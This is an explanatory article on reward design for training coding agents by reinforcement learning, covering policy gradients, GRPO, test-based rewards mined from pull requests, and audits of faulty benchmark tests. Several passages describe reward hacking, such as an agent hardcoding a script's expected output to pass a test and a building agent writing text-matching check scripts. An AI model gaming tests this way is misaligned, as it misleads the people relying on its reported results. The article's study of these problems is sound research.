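# Reward signals for coding agents: tests, credit over long edit sequences, and action traces

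## How a coding agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A coding agent is a large language model that works on a software project through a program called a harness. The harness runs the model's commands and returns the output, so the model can open and edit files, run the code and finally submit a patch, which is a set of line changes to the project. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a verifier (usually a test suite) scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely.

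A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of a project's code and check the result. Developers write tests to catch their own mistakes. Two properties of tests cause most of the problems in using them as a source of reward. A suite produces one overall result at the end of an attempt that may take dozens of commands, and it checks only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

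### One attempt, command by command

*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical harness. The model has ordinary Unix shell commands, an edit command that replaces a range of lines in a file, a few search and navigation tools, and a submit command that ends the attempt. On each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input for the next turn.

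Their paper includes an example in which an agent fixes a script that should print the first ten prime numbers. The agent copies the script into a file and runs it, and the output is 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 13, which wrongly includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The bug is in the one line that checks whether a number is prime by trying divisors from 2 up to its square root. Python's range function leaves out its upper end, so the search stops one short. For 4, 6 and 8 the script tries no divisors, and for 9 it tries only 2. The agent adds 1 to the upper end, runs the script again, gets the correct list ending in 29, and submits. The attempt takes six commands.

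Training tasks have the same structure but come from real projects. In one, a user of the DeepChem library reported that a dataset still showed its old size after the user removed a row. The developers' own fix added one line. The test that determines the reward builds a ten-row dataset, drops one row, and checks that the reported size is nine. It fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code.

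In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action based on everything that has happened so far in the attempt. An action here is everything the model writes in one turn, including both reasoning and command. The model writes it token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A trajectory is the complete sequence of one attempt (often called a rollout), from the task description through every action and the resulting output to the submission. The reward is the number that the verifier assigns to the trajectory. Golubev and colleagues use a basic reward of 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, with no reward for any step before the last.

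### From a verdict to a change in the weights

Training aims to raise the average reward over all the attempts the model might make. We write θ for the model's weights, τ for an attempt (called a trajectory), R(τ) for its reward, and J(θ) for the average reward. The usual way to improve a neural network is to compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the quantity of interest fastest. But a test suite is not differentiable, because it returns only a pass or a fail.

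What does change smoothly with the weights is how often the model writes one patch rather than another, and the policy-gradient identity makes use of this:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | hₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ after the history hₜ, the sum runs over all the actions in an attempt, and E is the average over attempts that the current model makes. For each action, the formula takes the change in weights that would make that action more likely and multiplies it by the reward of the whole attempt. It then adds up these products within each attempt and averages the totals over attempts.

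The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the identity as follows. The average reward is the sum of each possible trajectory's probability times its reward, and only the probabilities depend on the model's weights. The gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p, so the gradient of the sum can be written as an average, which a trainer can estimate from a sample of the model's attempts. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability splits into one term for each action and one for each response of the computer. The computer's responses do not depend on the weights once the action is fixed, so their terms have zero gradient. The trainer therefore only needs to run the shell, the repository and the tests, and does not need a mathematical description of them.

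Training with the unmodified formula is inefficient when rewards are 0 or 1. Failed attempts contribute nothing, successful ones push up the probability of every action they contain, and the gradient estimate varies widely from batch to batch depending on which few attempts passed. The remedy is to subtract a baseline b, roughly the expected reward, from the reward R. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the action, because the probabilities of all possible actions always add up to 1, so a constant multiplied into the formula pushes some up and others down by amounts that cancel. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the actions of an attempt more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, so failures now contribute to training too.

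### Scoring attempts against each other

The methods differ mainly in how they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. If the agent makes four attempts at the prime-number bug and one passes, the mean reward is 0.25. The passing attempt has a centred advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt has 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

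Standard GRPO then divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives rare outcomes more weight. A single success among ten attempts gets an advantage of 3, while each of five successes among ten gets 1. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) compares each attempt's reward with the mean reward of the other attempts, so an attempt's own reward is not part of its baseline. For the group of four, the numbers are as follows.

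| | Passing attempt | Each failing attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Reward minus group mean | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Also divided by the standard deviation (GRPO) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Reward minus mean of the other three (RLOO) | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The RLOO values are the centred ones multiplied by 4/3, so for a fixed group size, choosing between them only changes the step size. Dividing by the standard deviation is a bigger change because it weights tasks according to how often the model solves them.

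Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, gets its baseline from a learned value function, a second model that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. This allows each token to have its own advantage. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the second model takes up about as much memory as the language model itself and is hard to train when the only score arrives at the last token. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that most of PPO's machinery is unnecessary for language models. In their experiments, even the plain policy gradient beat PPO on every pairing of model and dataset. However, they were training on human preferences, where the model writes a single answer and stops. An agent gets new information after every command, and their result does not settle whether a value function would be worth the extra memory and training difficulty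 in that setting.

GRPO keeps PPO's way of correcting for reused attempts. Generating attempts is slow, so trainers often take several gradient steps on the same batch, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that produced the attempts. Both methods correct for this with the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and stop pushing a token's probability once that ratio has passed a set limit in the desired direction. In the first stage of their training, Golubev and colleagues set the limits at a 30% increase and a 20% decrease.

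Under group comparison, if all the attempts at a task pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The useful tasks are therefore those the current model solves occasionally. Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts per task and dropped those with zero advantage. Later in training, they also removed tasks that the model had never solved or by then solved most of the time.

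GRPO gives every valid token in a response the same advantage (*OR Else*, 2026), so it makes no comparisons within an attempt. In the prime-number example, the edit that repaired the loop and the command that created the file would both get +0.75. This does little harm over six commands but more over sixty.

### Why code, and how the method came to it

Reinforcement learning on language models became widely known through human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains against the reward model's scores. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, and the reward model can be wrong. Training on code can avoid both problems, because a machine can check whether a program passes its tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than fifty papers,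 add that compilers and tests give scores that do not depend on any model, whereas learned evaluators can drift as models change. Training on such scores is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ExecuCritic* (2026) describes the usual setup for code, in which a solution receives a reward of 1 if it passes all the hidden tests, which the model cannot see, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm is typically GRPO.

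Masud and colleagues class tests as a check that takes few resources for short programs but many for issues in whole repositories, where each attempt needs its own working copy of the project and its own running environment. Golubev and colleagues ran every attempt in a separate container, and each round of training had to wait for the slowest attempt in the batch.

Reinforcement learning for code began with short programs. In *CodeRL*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model on programming problems with a graded reward: −1.0 if the program did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. Earlier systems had learned by imitating reference programs, but Le and colleagues cited findings that textual resemblance to a reference is a poor guide to whether a program works. Even this early work sought finer feedback than a single reward for the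 finished program. It trained a second network, a critic, to predict the test outcome from the program's text, and used it to give feedback on individual tokens. The results were modest by current standards, with the model solving a little over 2% of APPS, a set of hard programming problems, on the first try.

RLEF, by Gehring and colleagues in 2024, moved from writing a program in one attempt to repairing it over several turns. According to Masud and colleagues, it rewarded the model based on the results of executing its code.

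In February 2025, *SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to real repositories without running tests. Running each project's tests would have been too expensive, and many projects had no working environment. The model was instead trained on GitHub issues and rewarded for writing patches similar to those developers had used to resolve them. A standard Python routine scored the similarity from 0 to 1, and a badly formatted answer received −1. The model did not act as an agent during this training, but received the full text of the relevant files and wrote its edits in one go. It still resolved 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that humans had checked, when a selection procedure could choose among 500 candidate patches for each issue.

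Later in 2025, Golubev and colleagues combined real repositories, an agent that acts over many turns, and a reward from running the tests. They started from an open model with 72 billion parameters that resolved 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Supervised training on the model's own successful attempts, which mostly taught it to format its commands properly, raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 39%. The 39% is for a single attempt per issue, so it isn't directly comparable to SWE-RL's 41%. The increase from 20% to 39% is more informative because the harness and base model stayed the same, although part of the gain came with a longer context and a higher limit on turns.

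### What the formula leaves out

The policy gradient contains the probabilities of the agent's actions and a number at the end, but no term for whether the bug was fixed. Suppose the only test for the prime-number script compares its output with the correct list. An agent could delete the search for divisors and have the script print the ten correct numbers directly. The test would pass, and in a group with three failures this attempt would get the same +0.75 as a genuine repair, so training would make the trick more likely.

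Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Test gaming is the narrower case in which the agent gets the tests to pass without solving the task. Golubev and colleagues evidently anticipated this, since their prompt forbids the agent to modify existing tests and asks for a solution that is not "hardcoded to the specific cases" in the issue. But their reward consists only of the test result and a penalty for long attempts, neither of which measures whether a solution is general. They also observed that a pass-or-fail reward encourages the agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it has probably not found a solution.

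A reward of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the tests pass when, and only when, the task is done. It also doesn't show which of the many steps in the attempt earned the reward, or whether the agent got it by repairing the code or by getting round the tests.

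## Building a reward from a repository's tests

Most of the tests behind these rewards come from public repositories. When developers fix a bug in an open-source project, they propose the change as a pull request, a set of edits that the maintainers review and merge if they accept it. Careful developers also name the issue the pull request resolves and add a test that would have caught the bug. That gives a trainer a description of the problem, a human solution, and a way to tell broken code from repaired code. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned such pull requests into a benchmark, and the pipelines that now produce training tasks mostly follow its steps.

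### From a pull request to a runnable task

The pipeline starts by choosing pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 from twelve popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed test files.

It then splits each pull request into a test patch, which contains the changes to the tests, and a fix patch, which contains everything else. The fix patch is the developers' own solution, so it serves as the reference patch. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) puts a file's changes in the test patch if its path contains "test" or "e2e" (end-to-end). This method fails in languages that allow tests inside ordinary source files, so *SWE-rebench V2* flags such tasks. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the changes instead.

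Next, the pipeline restores the repository to its state just before the pull request, ideally without the later history, where an agent could look up the fix.

Building a container is the hardest step. A container packages the project with its language runtime and every library it needs, so that the tests run the same way on any machine. An old project may need a particular compiler version, a missing system library, or credentials for a private package server. Early benchmarks often relied on people to work out the installation, but recent pipelines give the job to an agent. Badertdinov and colleagues use an agent that inspects the repository, tries to install it, runs the tests, and revises its commands when something breaks, which takes about 25 turns per repository. For compiled languages such as C++, the agent also has to add a command that rebuilds the program after each patch, or the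 tests would run the old version.

Finally, the pipeline needs a script that runs the tests and reports the results. Chen and colleagues use a shell script called evaluation.sh and look only at its exit code, the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes. Zero means pass and anything else means fail, so the pipeline doesn't have to interpret the output of dozens of test tools. *SWE-Factory* (2025), which describes a similar pipeline for four languages, reports that exit codes agreed with manual inspection in every case. Badertdinov and colleagues wanted the result of each test, so they had a model write parsers that turn each repository's test logs into lists of passes and failures.

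### The validation rule

The pipeline checks the script by running it on two versions of the repository for which the correct result is known. The script must fail when only the test patch is applied, because the bug is still there, and pass when the fix patch is applied as well. The test in the DeepChem task from the previous section meets both conditions.

A test script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. If it passes on the broken code, it does not detect the bug. If it fails on the repaired code, which might happen because the container lacks a library, it would give the developers' own solution a reward of 0. Chen and colleagues give their building agent two commands that switch the repository between these two states, so the agent can check its own script. The pipeline also rejects scripts that break the rule and requests new ones. On held-out pull requests,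 these repeated checks raised the share of successful builds from 82.6% to 94%.

However, a script can satisfy the rule without running any of the project's code. In one example, a Scala bug, the agent wrote a script that searched the source files for text that the fix added. The script fails before the fix and passes after it, as the rule requires. It would be useless as a source of reward because it would accept a patch that contained the expected text along with a logical error, and reject a working patch that used different text.

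Such scripts are fairly common. Claude Opus 4.5 produced scripts that satisfied the rule for 85.0% of 320 pull requests, but the figure fell to 77.8% when Chen and colleagues excluded scripts that merely matched text. For a smaller model that they had trained for the job, the figures were 82.5% and 78.4%. In their pipeline, a language model reads each script and rejects those that merely match text while the building agent is still working, so the agent can try again. The same trained model does both the building and the checking, so it could accept a script that uses a trick it doesn't recognise.

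### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

A pipeline that records each test's result can compare the runs before and after the reference patch. Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the patch and pass after it, check whether the agent has solved the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both times, check whether the agent has broken anything else. Tests that fail both times belong to neither set.

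Let F be the set of fail-to-pass tests and P the set of pass-to-pass tests. For an agent's patch p, let x(t, p) be 1 if test t passes with the patch applied and 0 if it fails. The reward is the product over both sets:

R(p) = ∏ x(t, p), over all tests t in F ∪ P

A single failure makes the product 0, so the reward is 1 only if every test in both sets passes. A patch that cannot be applied to the code also gets 0. The validation rule requires R = 1 for the reference patch and R = 0 for an empty patch. An empty patch fails every test in F, so it gets R = 0 whenever F contains at least one test.

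Suppose a small library converts text such as "1h30m" into seconds, and a user reports that it ignores the minutes. The suite has 60 tests once the pipeline has applied the test patch. Before the fix, 55 pass and 5 fail. After the fix, 58 pass and 2 still fail because they need a database that the container lacks. Three tests went from failing to passing, so F has 3 tests and P has 55. Four attempts at the task might turn out like this (all the numbers are invented):

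| Attempt | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Pass-to-pass tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the parser | 3 of 3 | 55 of 55 | 1 |
| Handles "1h30m" but not "1h 30m" | 2 of 3 | 55 of 55 | 0 |
| Repairs the parser but breaks plain numbers such as "90" | 3 of 3 | 54 of 55 | 0 |
| Changes nothing | 0 of 3 | 55 of 55 | 0 |

The attempt that changes nothing would get the full reward if the formula used only P, and the attempt that breaks plain numbers would get it if the formula used only F. The formula also gives no partial credit. The third attempt passes 57 of the 58 tests and gets 0, the same as the attempt that changes nothing.

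A SWE-bench task has on average about 9 fail-to-pass tests out of 121, though a few very large tasks raise these averages. The median task has 51 additional tests that check existing behaviour. Later benchmarks use the same rule for other languages, including one for Java that *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) describes.

How well a reward protects existing behaviour depends on how many tests the script runs. Badertdinov and colleagues always run the project's full suite, partly to catch side effects. Chen and colleagues let the building agent choose between running the developers' tests and writing a new one. Their validation rule only requires the script to distinguish the broken state from the repaired one, so a script that runs a single fail-to-pass test would satisfy the rule even with P empty.

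### Which tasks the builders throw away

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. If one of the deciding tests is flaky, a correct patch sometimes gets a reward of 0, and training then makes the actions behind it less likely. Golubev and colleagues ran each task's tests 50 times and removed tasks with inconsistent results. Most of the inconsistency came from calls to external services and from floating-point inaccuracies.

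Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, had another reason to want repeatable tests, because their training method restores an attempt partway through and tries a different action from there. They ran each task's reference patch three times, with different random seeds and the tests in shuffled order, and kept the task only if all three runs gave the same results. This removed 166 of the 2,438 tasks (6.8%) in the Python collection that *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced, and 9.4% of the candidates from the original SWE-rebench. This left 3,472 tasks, 2,272 from SWE-Gym and 1,200 from SWE-rebench. They also froze the version of every package and recorded the responses to web requests, so that later runs would get the same data.

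Three runs will miss many mildly flaky tests. If a test fails at random one time in twenty, it gives the same result three times in a row about 86% of the time, so the task would usually stay in the dataset. Over 50 runs, the test would fail at least once about 92% of the time. Shuffling the test order and changing the random seed help expose tests that depend on them, but not tests that depend on a service that is occasionally slow.

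Some tests cannot run before the fix, for example because they call a function that the fix creates. *SWE-Factory* calls tasks with such tests error2pass and argues that they make models look weaker than they are. Golubev and colleagues removed tasks whose tests failed on missing names or imports, because the agent would have had to guess the names the developers chose.

Trainers also remove tasks that the current model always or never solves, because these produce only zero advantages. If the model solves a task 1% of the time, only about 10% of ten-attempt groups contain both a success and a failure, so most of the computing time spent on the task is wasted. At a 10% solve rate, about 65% of groups are mixed. Chen and colleagues first run the untrained model on every task and drop those that are too easy or too hard. Removing never-solved tasks also helps remove defective ones, since *The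 Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, found far more defective tasks among them than among tasks that the model solves often.

### Two large collections

SWE-rebench V2 contains 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Badertdinov and colleagues report how many pull requests survived each stage:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Share kept from the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 29,511,758 | |
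| Include tests | 8,593,722 | 29% |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 9% |
| From suitable repositories | 583,809 | 72% |
| Run successfully, with a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 7% |
| Clear issue text, according to three language models | 33,049 | 80% |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 97% |

About one pull request in 920 became a task. Much of the loss in the 7% row comes from installation, because the agent got only one attempt per repository, to limit cost, and succeeded with about a fifth of them. In a separate trial on 103 tasks whose correct setup was already known, the strongest configuration succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten, so a large share of the discarded pull requests were probably usable. The language-model calls for installation cost only about $1,900, but the pipeline also had to build 583,809 containers at nearly three minutes each, and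 the finished ones take up 26 tebibytes.

Too few pull requests have linked issues, so Badertdinov and colleagues released over 120,000 further tasks with problem statements that a model wrote from the pull request's description and code. Because the model has seen the solution, its statements can reveal part of it. In a check of 509 of these statements, 23% revealed some implementation detail beyond the reference description and 2.4% revealed the solution outright.

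SWE-Universe is about 25 times as large, with 807,693 tasks from 52,960 repositories. Chen and colleagues filtered 33.3 million pull requests to about a million candidates and built a working task from 76% of those. This yield is much higher than the 7% in the table, at least partly because the methods differ. Badertdinov and colleagues work out one installation per repository and reuse it for every pull request, including old ones it may not suit. The agent in SWE-Universe sets up each pull request separately, can revise its script many times, and may write its own test when the developers' tests are hard to run. This produces more tasks, but some of the rewards depend on a test that a model wrote. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes a collection of 100,000 tasks built from 6 million pull requests, and also uses an agent to create tests.

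Some evidence suggests that rewards at this scale are good enough to learn from. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on their tasks, and its score on a multilingual version of SWE-bench rose from about 32% to 42%. They did not train the same model on a smaller, stricter collection, so we can't tell whether the extra tasks make up for the looser checks. Badertdinov and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning on their tasks.

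### Making tasks by breaking working code

Mining depends on bugs that somebody has already fixed. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) instead sets up a working repository first and then puts bugs into it. A candidate bug becomes a task if it makes at least one passing test fail. The tests it breaks are the fail-to-pass tests, and undoing the bug is a known solution.

They created bugs in several ways. A language model can insert a mistake into a function, or rewrite the function from only its header and description. A simple program can alter the code, for instance by removing a loop or changing an operator. A model can also undo an old pull request in the current version of the code, and the pipeline can combine several small bugs into a larger one. When they asked a model for a mistake, 56% of the results broke a test, compared with 35% when they asked it only to rewrite a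 function. A model then writes the issue text from the bug, one of the failing tests and the test output.

SWE-smith produced 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories for $1,360 and about 20 hours of human work. All the tasks from one repository share a container, so the collection needs 295 gigabytes of storage. Yang and colleagues estimate that the same number of SWE-bench-style tasks, each with its own container, would need 50 to 150 terabytes.

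A mined task usually includes some tests that a developer wrote or changed for that issue. In a synthetic task, the tests existed before the bug, and the pipeline discards any bug they don't catch. Synthetic tasks therefore cover only behaviour that a project already tests, and most require the agent to restore something that used to work rather than add something new.

To see whether this matters for training, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model separately on 507 successful attempts from each of four types of task and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 9.2% of the problems after training on undone pull requests, the type closest to mined tasks. It solved 8.8% after training on rewritten functions and 8.6% after mechanical changes, both well within the margin of error of the first result. Deliberately inserted mistakes led to only 5.7%. Cheap synthetic bugs can therefore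 be about as useful as realistic ones, depending on how they are made. However, the model learned by imitating successful attempts, and reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures, might rank the types differently.

### Scoring the text of a patch instead

SWE-RL avoids all this work of getting tests to run by rewarding a patch for its textual similarity to the reference patch. This requires no container, installation or test run, and pull requests don't need to include tests. Wei and colleagues could therefore draw on about 11 million pull requests, from which they selected bug fixes with a linked issue.

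The routine that computes the similarity finds matching stretches of text in two strings, doubles the number of matching characters, and divides by their combined length. Suppose the reference solution to the prime-number bug from the previous section searches for divisors in `range(2, int(n**0.5) + 1)`. An agent might write `range(2, math.isqrt(n) + 1)`, which uses Python's built-in integer square root and is equally correct. Another might write `range(2, int(n**0.5) - 1)`, which still misses divisors. If we compare just these expressions, the correct one scores 0.73, while the wrong one scores 0.96 because only one of its characters differs from the reference. In a group with only these two attempts, training would make the wrong one more likely.

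The reward generally penalises correct solutions that look different from the developers' own, such as those that use another algorithm, change another file or pick other variable names. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the model from exploring equivalent solutions. When they used a stricter reward, which gave 1 only for an exact match with the reference patch, the model repaired 29.0% of SWE-bench Verified issues, against 34.8% with the similarity score (in both cases the model received the files that needed editing). The average reward under exact matching stayed near zero throughout training because real patches vary too much for the model to reproduce one exactly.

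Similarity is a usable signal when nobody can run the code, and the model improved with it. But it misjudges working patches that look unfamiliar, which a test suite handles well. Wei and colleagues named running the code as a next step.

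## When the tests disagree with the task

The validation rule runs a test script on two patches, the reference patch and an empty one, and an agent's patch is almost never either of these. Passing validation therefore shows that some patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will pass or that every wrong patch will fail. The tests can reject a correct patch (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive), and both happen even when the agent sincerely attempts the task.

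### How the errors arise

Some tests depend on a name that doesn't appear in the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagram generator to read type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, so a patch without a function of that name fails at the import even if it solves the problem.

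Other tests check behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the pull request resolved three issues, but the description includes only one. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

A test can also require an exact string. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, give an example from pandas, a data-analysis library. The issue asks for a warning that a certain kind of input will stop working but doesn't suggest any wording, and the test accepts only the wording the developers chose.

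False positives mostly come from thin coverage. In the duration library from the previous section, the patch that broke plain numbers got a reward of 0 only because one of the 55 pass-to-pass tests checked plain numbers. In another pandas task, a model's patch passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. Zhang and colleagues exposed the mistake with a script that gave the same output on the original code and the reference patch, but a different one on the model's patch.

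### What a wrong reward does to a group

Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task and four of the patches are correct. The table shows the centred advantages (reward minus group mean) if all four correct patches pass the tests and the wrong ones fail, if two of the correct patches fail, and if one of the wrong patches passes.

| | All judged correctly | Two correct patches rejected | One wrong patch accepted |
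|---|---|---|---|
| Group mean | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Correct patch, passes | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.375 |
| Correct patch, rejected | | −0.25 | |
| Wrong patch, accepted | | | +0.375 |
| Wrong patch, fails | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.625 |

A rejected correct patch gets −0.25 instead of +0.5, and a patch that doesn't work at all also gets −0.25. The two correct patches that still pass get +0.75, so training favours whatever distinguishes them from the rejected ones, which may be only that they happened to use the name the tests expect.

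Zhang and colleagues recorded a group like this for the pandas warning. All eight attempts added the warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, and four failed only the test of the wording. Without that test, those four would also have passed, making six of eight, and their advantage would have been +0.25 instead of −0.25. With the test included, the model was mostly learning to word warnings the way the pandas developers do.

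If the tests reject all eight patches, the task only wastes computing time, because every advantage is zero.

### Two benchmark audits

SWE-bench Verified should have few of these errors, because OpenAI created it in 2024 to remove them. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

In February 2026 OpenAI published a second audit. It covered the 138 problems (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

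The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where tests that reject correct patches are most expected. It amounts to 82 problems, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty. The true share could be higher, because problems whose tests accept incorrect patches tend to look solved and so be left out of the audit.

A model can sometimes pass an unfair test by remembering the project. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. In training, the reward for such a task would favour recalling the project's later history over repairing the code.

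OpenAI's recommended replacement was SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Agents investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently, and their review identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks are broken overall.

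In one of the broken tasks, the description specifies a single space at the start of a table-of-contents entry, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. The engineers also chose low test coverage as the main fault more often than the agents did, in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks compared with 4.1%. Judging whether a test suite leaves something out seems harder than noticing that a test is unfair.

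### An automated judge for training tasks

Five or six engineers per task is affordable for a few hundred tasks, but not for the 800,000 in SWE-Universe. The Qwen Team therefore built the judge described in *The Verification Horizon*, a language-model agent that works inside the task's container. It can read the repository and the tests, run commands, and in some versions consult the reference patch.

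The judge checks whether the instruction and the environment give an agent enough information to attempt the task. One description in the team's examples consists of the words "do-while loop", and another refers the reader to comments in a private Slack channel. The judge also checks whether the tests match the instruction, are stricter than it (which causes false negatives), or are more lenient (which causes false positives). One strict test requires a message that contains the developers' typo.

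The team compared the judge's answers with labels from human annotators. Precision is the share of the judge's positive labels that the annotators agreed with, and recall is the share of the annotators' positive labels that the judge also gave. A positive label presumably means the instruction is clear, or the tests match it. Each version below uses a majority vote of three judgements.

| Version of the judge | Clear instruction: precision / recall | Matching tests: precision / recall |
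|---|---|---|
| Basic | 95.5% / 92.2% | 73.5% / 76.6% |
| With worked examples | 100% / 85.7% | 78.7% / 78.7% |
| With examples and reference patch | 100% / 83.1% | 75.9% / 87.2% |

Matching is harder because the judge must understand the request and also work out from the source code which behaviour the tests exercise. The differences between the requested and tested behaviour are often subtle. With the reference patch, the judge recognised more of the matching tasks, but annotators had still rejected about a quarter of the tasks it accepted as matching. The percentages also look like fractions of only 47 matching tasks, so differences of a few points between versions may not mean much.

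The previous section's finding that never-solved tasks are often defective comes from this judge. A task with a solve rate of zero may therefore be impossible to solve from its description, rather than difficult.

The team then trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning with and without the judge's filter. Filtering improved results on SWE-bench Pro and the multilingual version of SWE-bench, but made no real difference on SWE-bench Verified. The gains are hard to interpret, because a filter that removes many unsolvable tasks also leaves more attempts for the solvable ones. That alone might improve the model, even if the remaining rewards were no more accurate than before.

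### Checking the verdicts by running code

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by auditing SWE-Gym, a common source of training tasks. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, compared each assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests with the issue. If either model thought an assertion might reject correct patches, coding agents wrote alternative patches that followed the issue but differed from the reference patch in the detail that the assertion checked. A task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected such a patch and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. When the models disagreed, they usually reviewed each other's patches and debated the case.

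By this standard, 1,091 of 2,001 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects correct patches. About half of these involved behaviour that the issue doesn't request. Running the patches proves that the tests reject them, but only a model judged whether the patches were correct. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts, and for 33 both agreed that neither the issue nor the repository settled what the test required. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high. Counting only the verdicts that both models confirmed gives 48%.

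The audit also supports the Qwen Team's finding about unsolved tasks. A 9-billion-parameter model attempted each of 512 sampled tasks eight times. Of the tasks it never solved, 74% had a test that rejects correct patches, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. The models that judged the assertions had not seen the solve rates. In one case, adding a sentence to the issue that stated the missing requirement raised successes from zero to seven out of eight.

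False positives were common too. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26% broke something in a way that a script could demonstrate. Counting only these patches misses incomplete fixes, so it probably understates the number of wrong patches. However, the researchers' own counts of incorrect patches in a sample of 15 were only 10 and 12.

They then trained the 9-billion-parameter model on several sets of 512 tasks, three times on each. The original and audited sets had about the same average difficulty. For another set, they replaced the never-solved tasks in the original set with tasks the model sometimes solved, as a trainer might do without looking at the tests. The table shows the average share of problems each model solved on two benchmarks.

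| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 problems) | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. The gains are small, and on each benchmark some runs on original tasks did as well as some on audited tasks. But averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks improved more than every run on original tasks. The difference appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 problems, the models trained on original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while those trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%.

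Replacing the never-solved tasks did not have the same effect, because flawed tasks that the model never solved made up 11% of all groups in the original set but less than 1% of the groups with non-zero advantages. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up about a fifth of the groups with non-zero advantages, and the replacement barely changed this share. A filter based on solve rates therefore removes the flawed tasks that waste computing time but keeps the ones that mislead the model.

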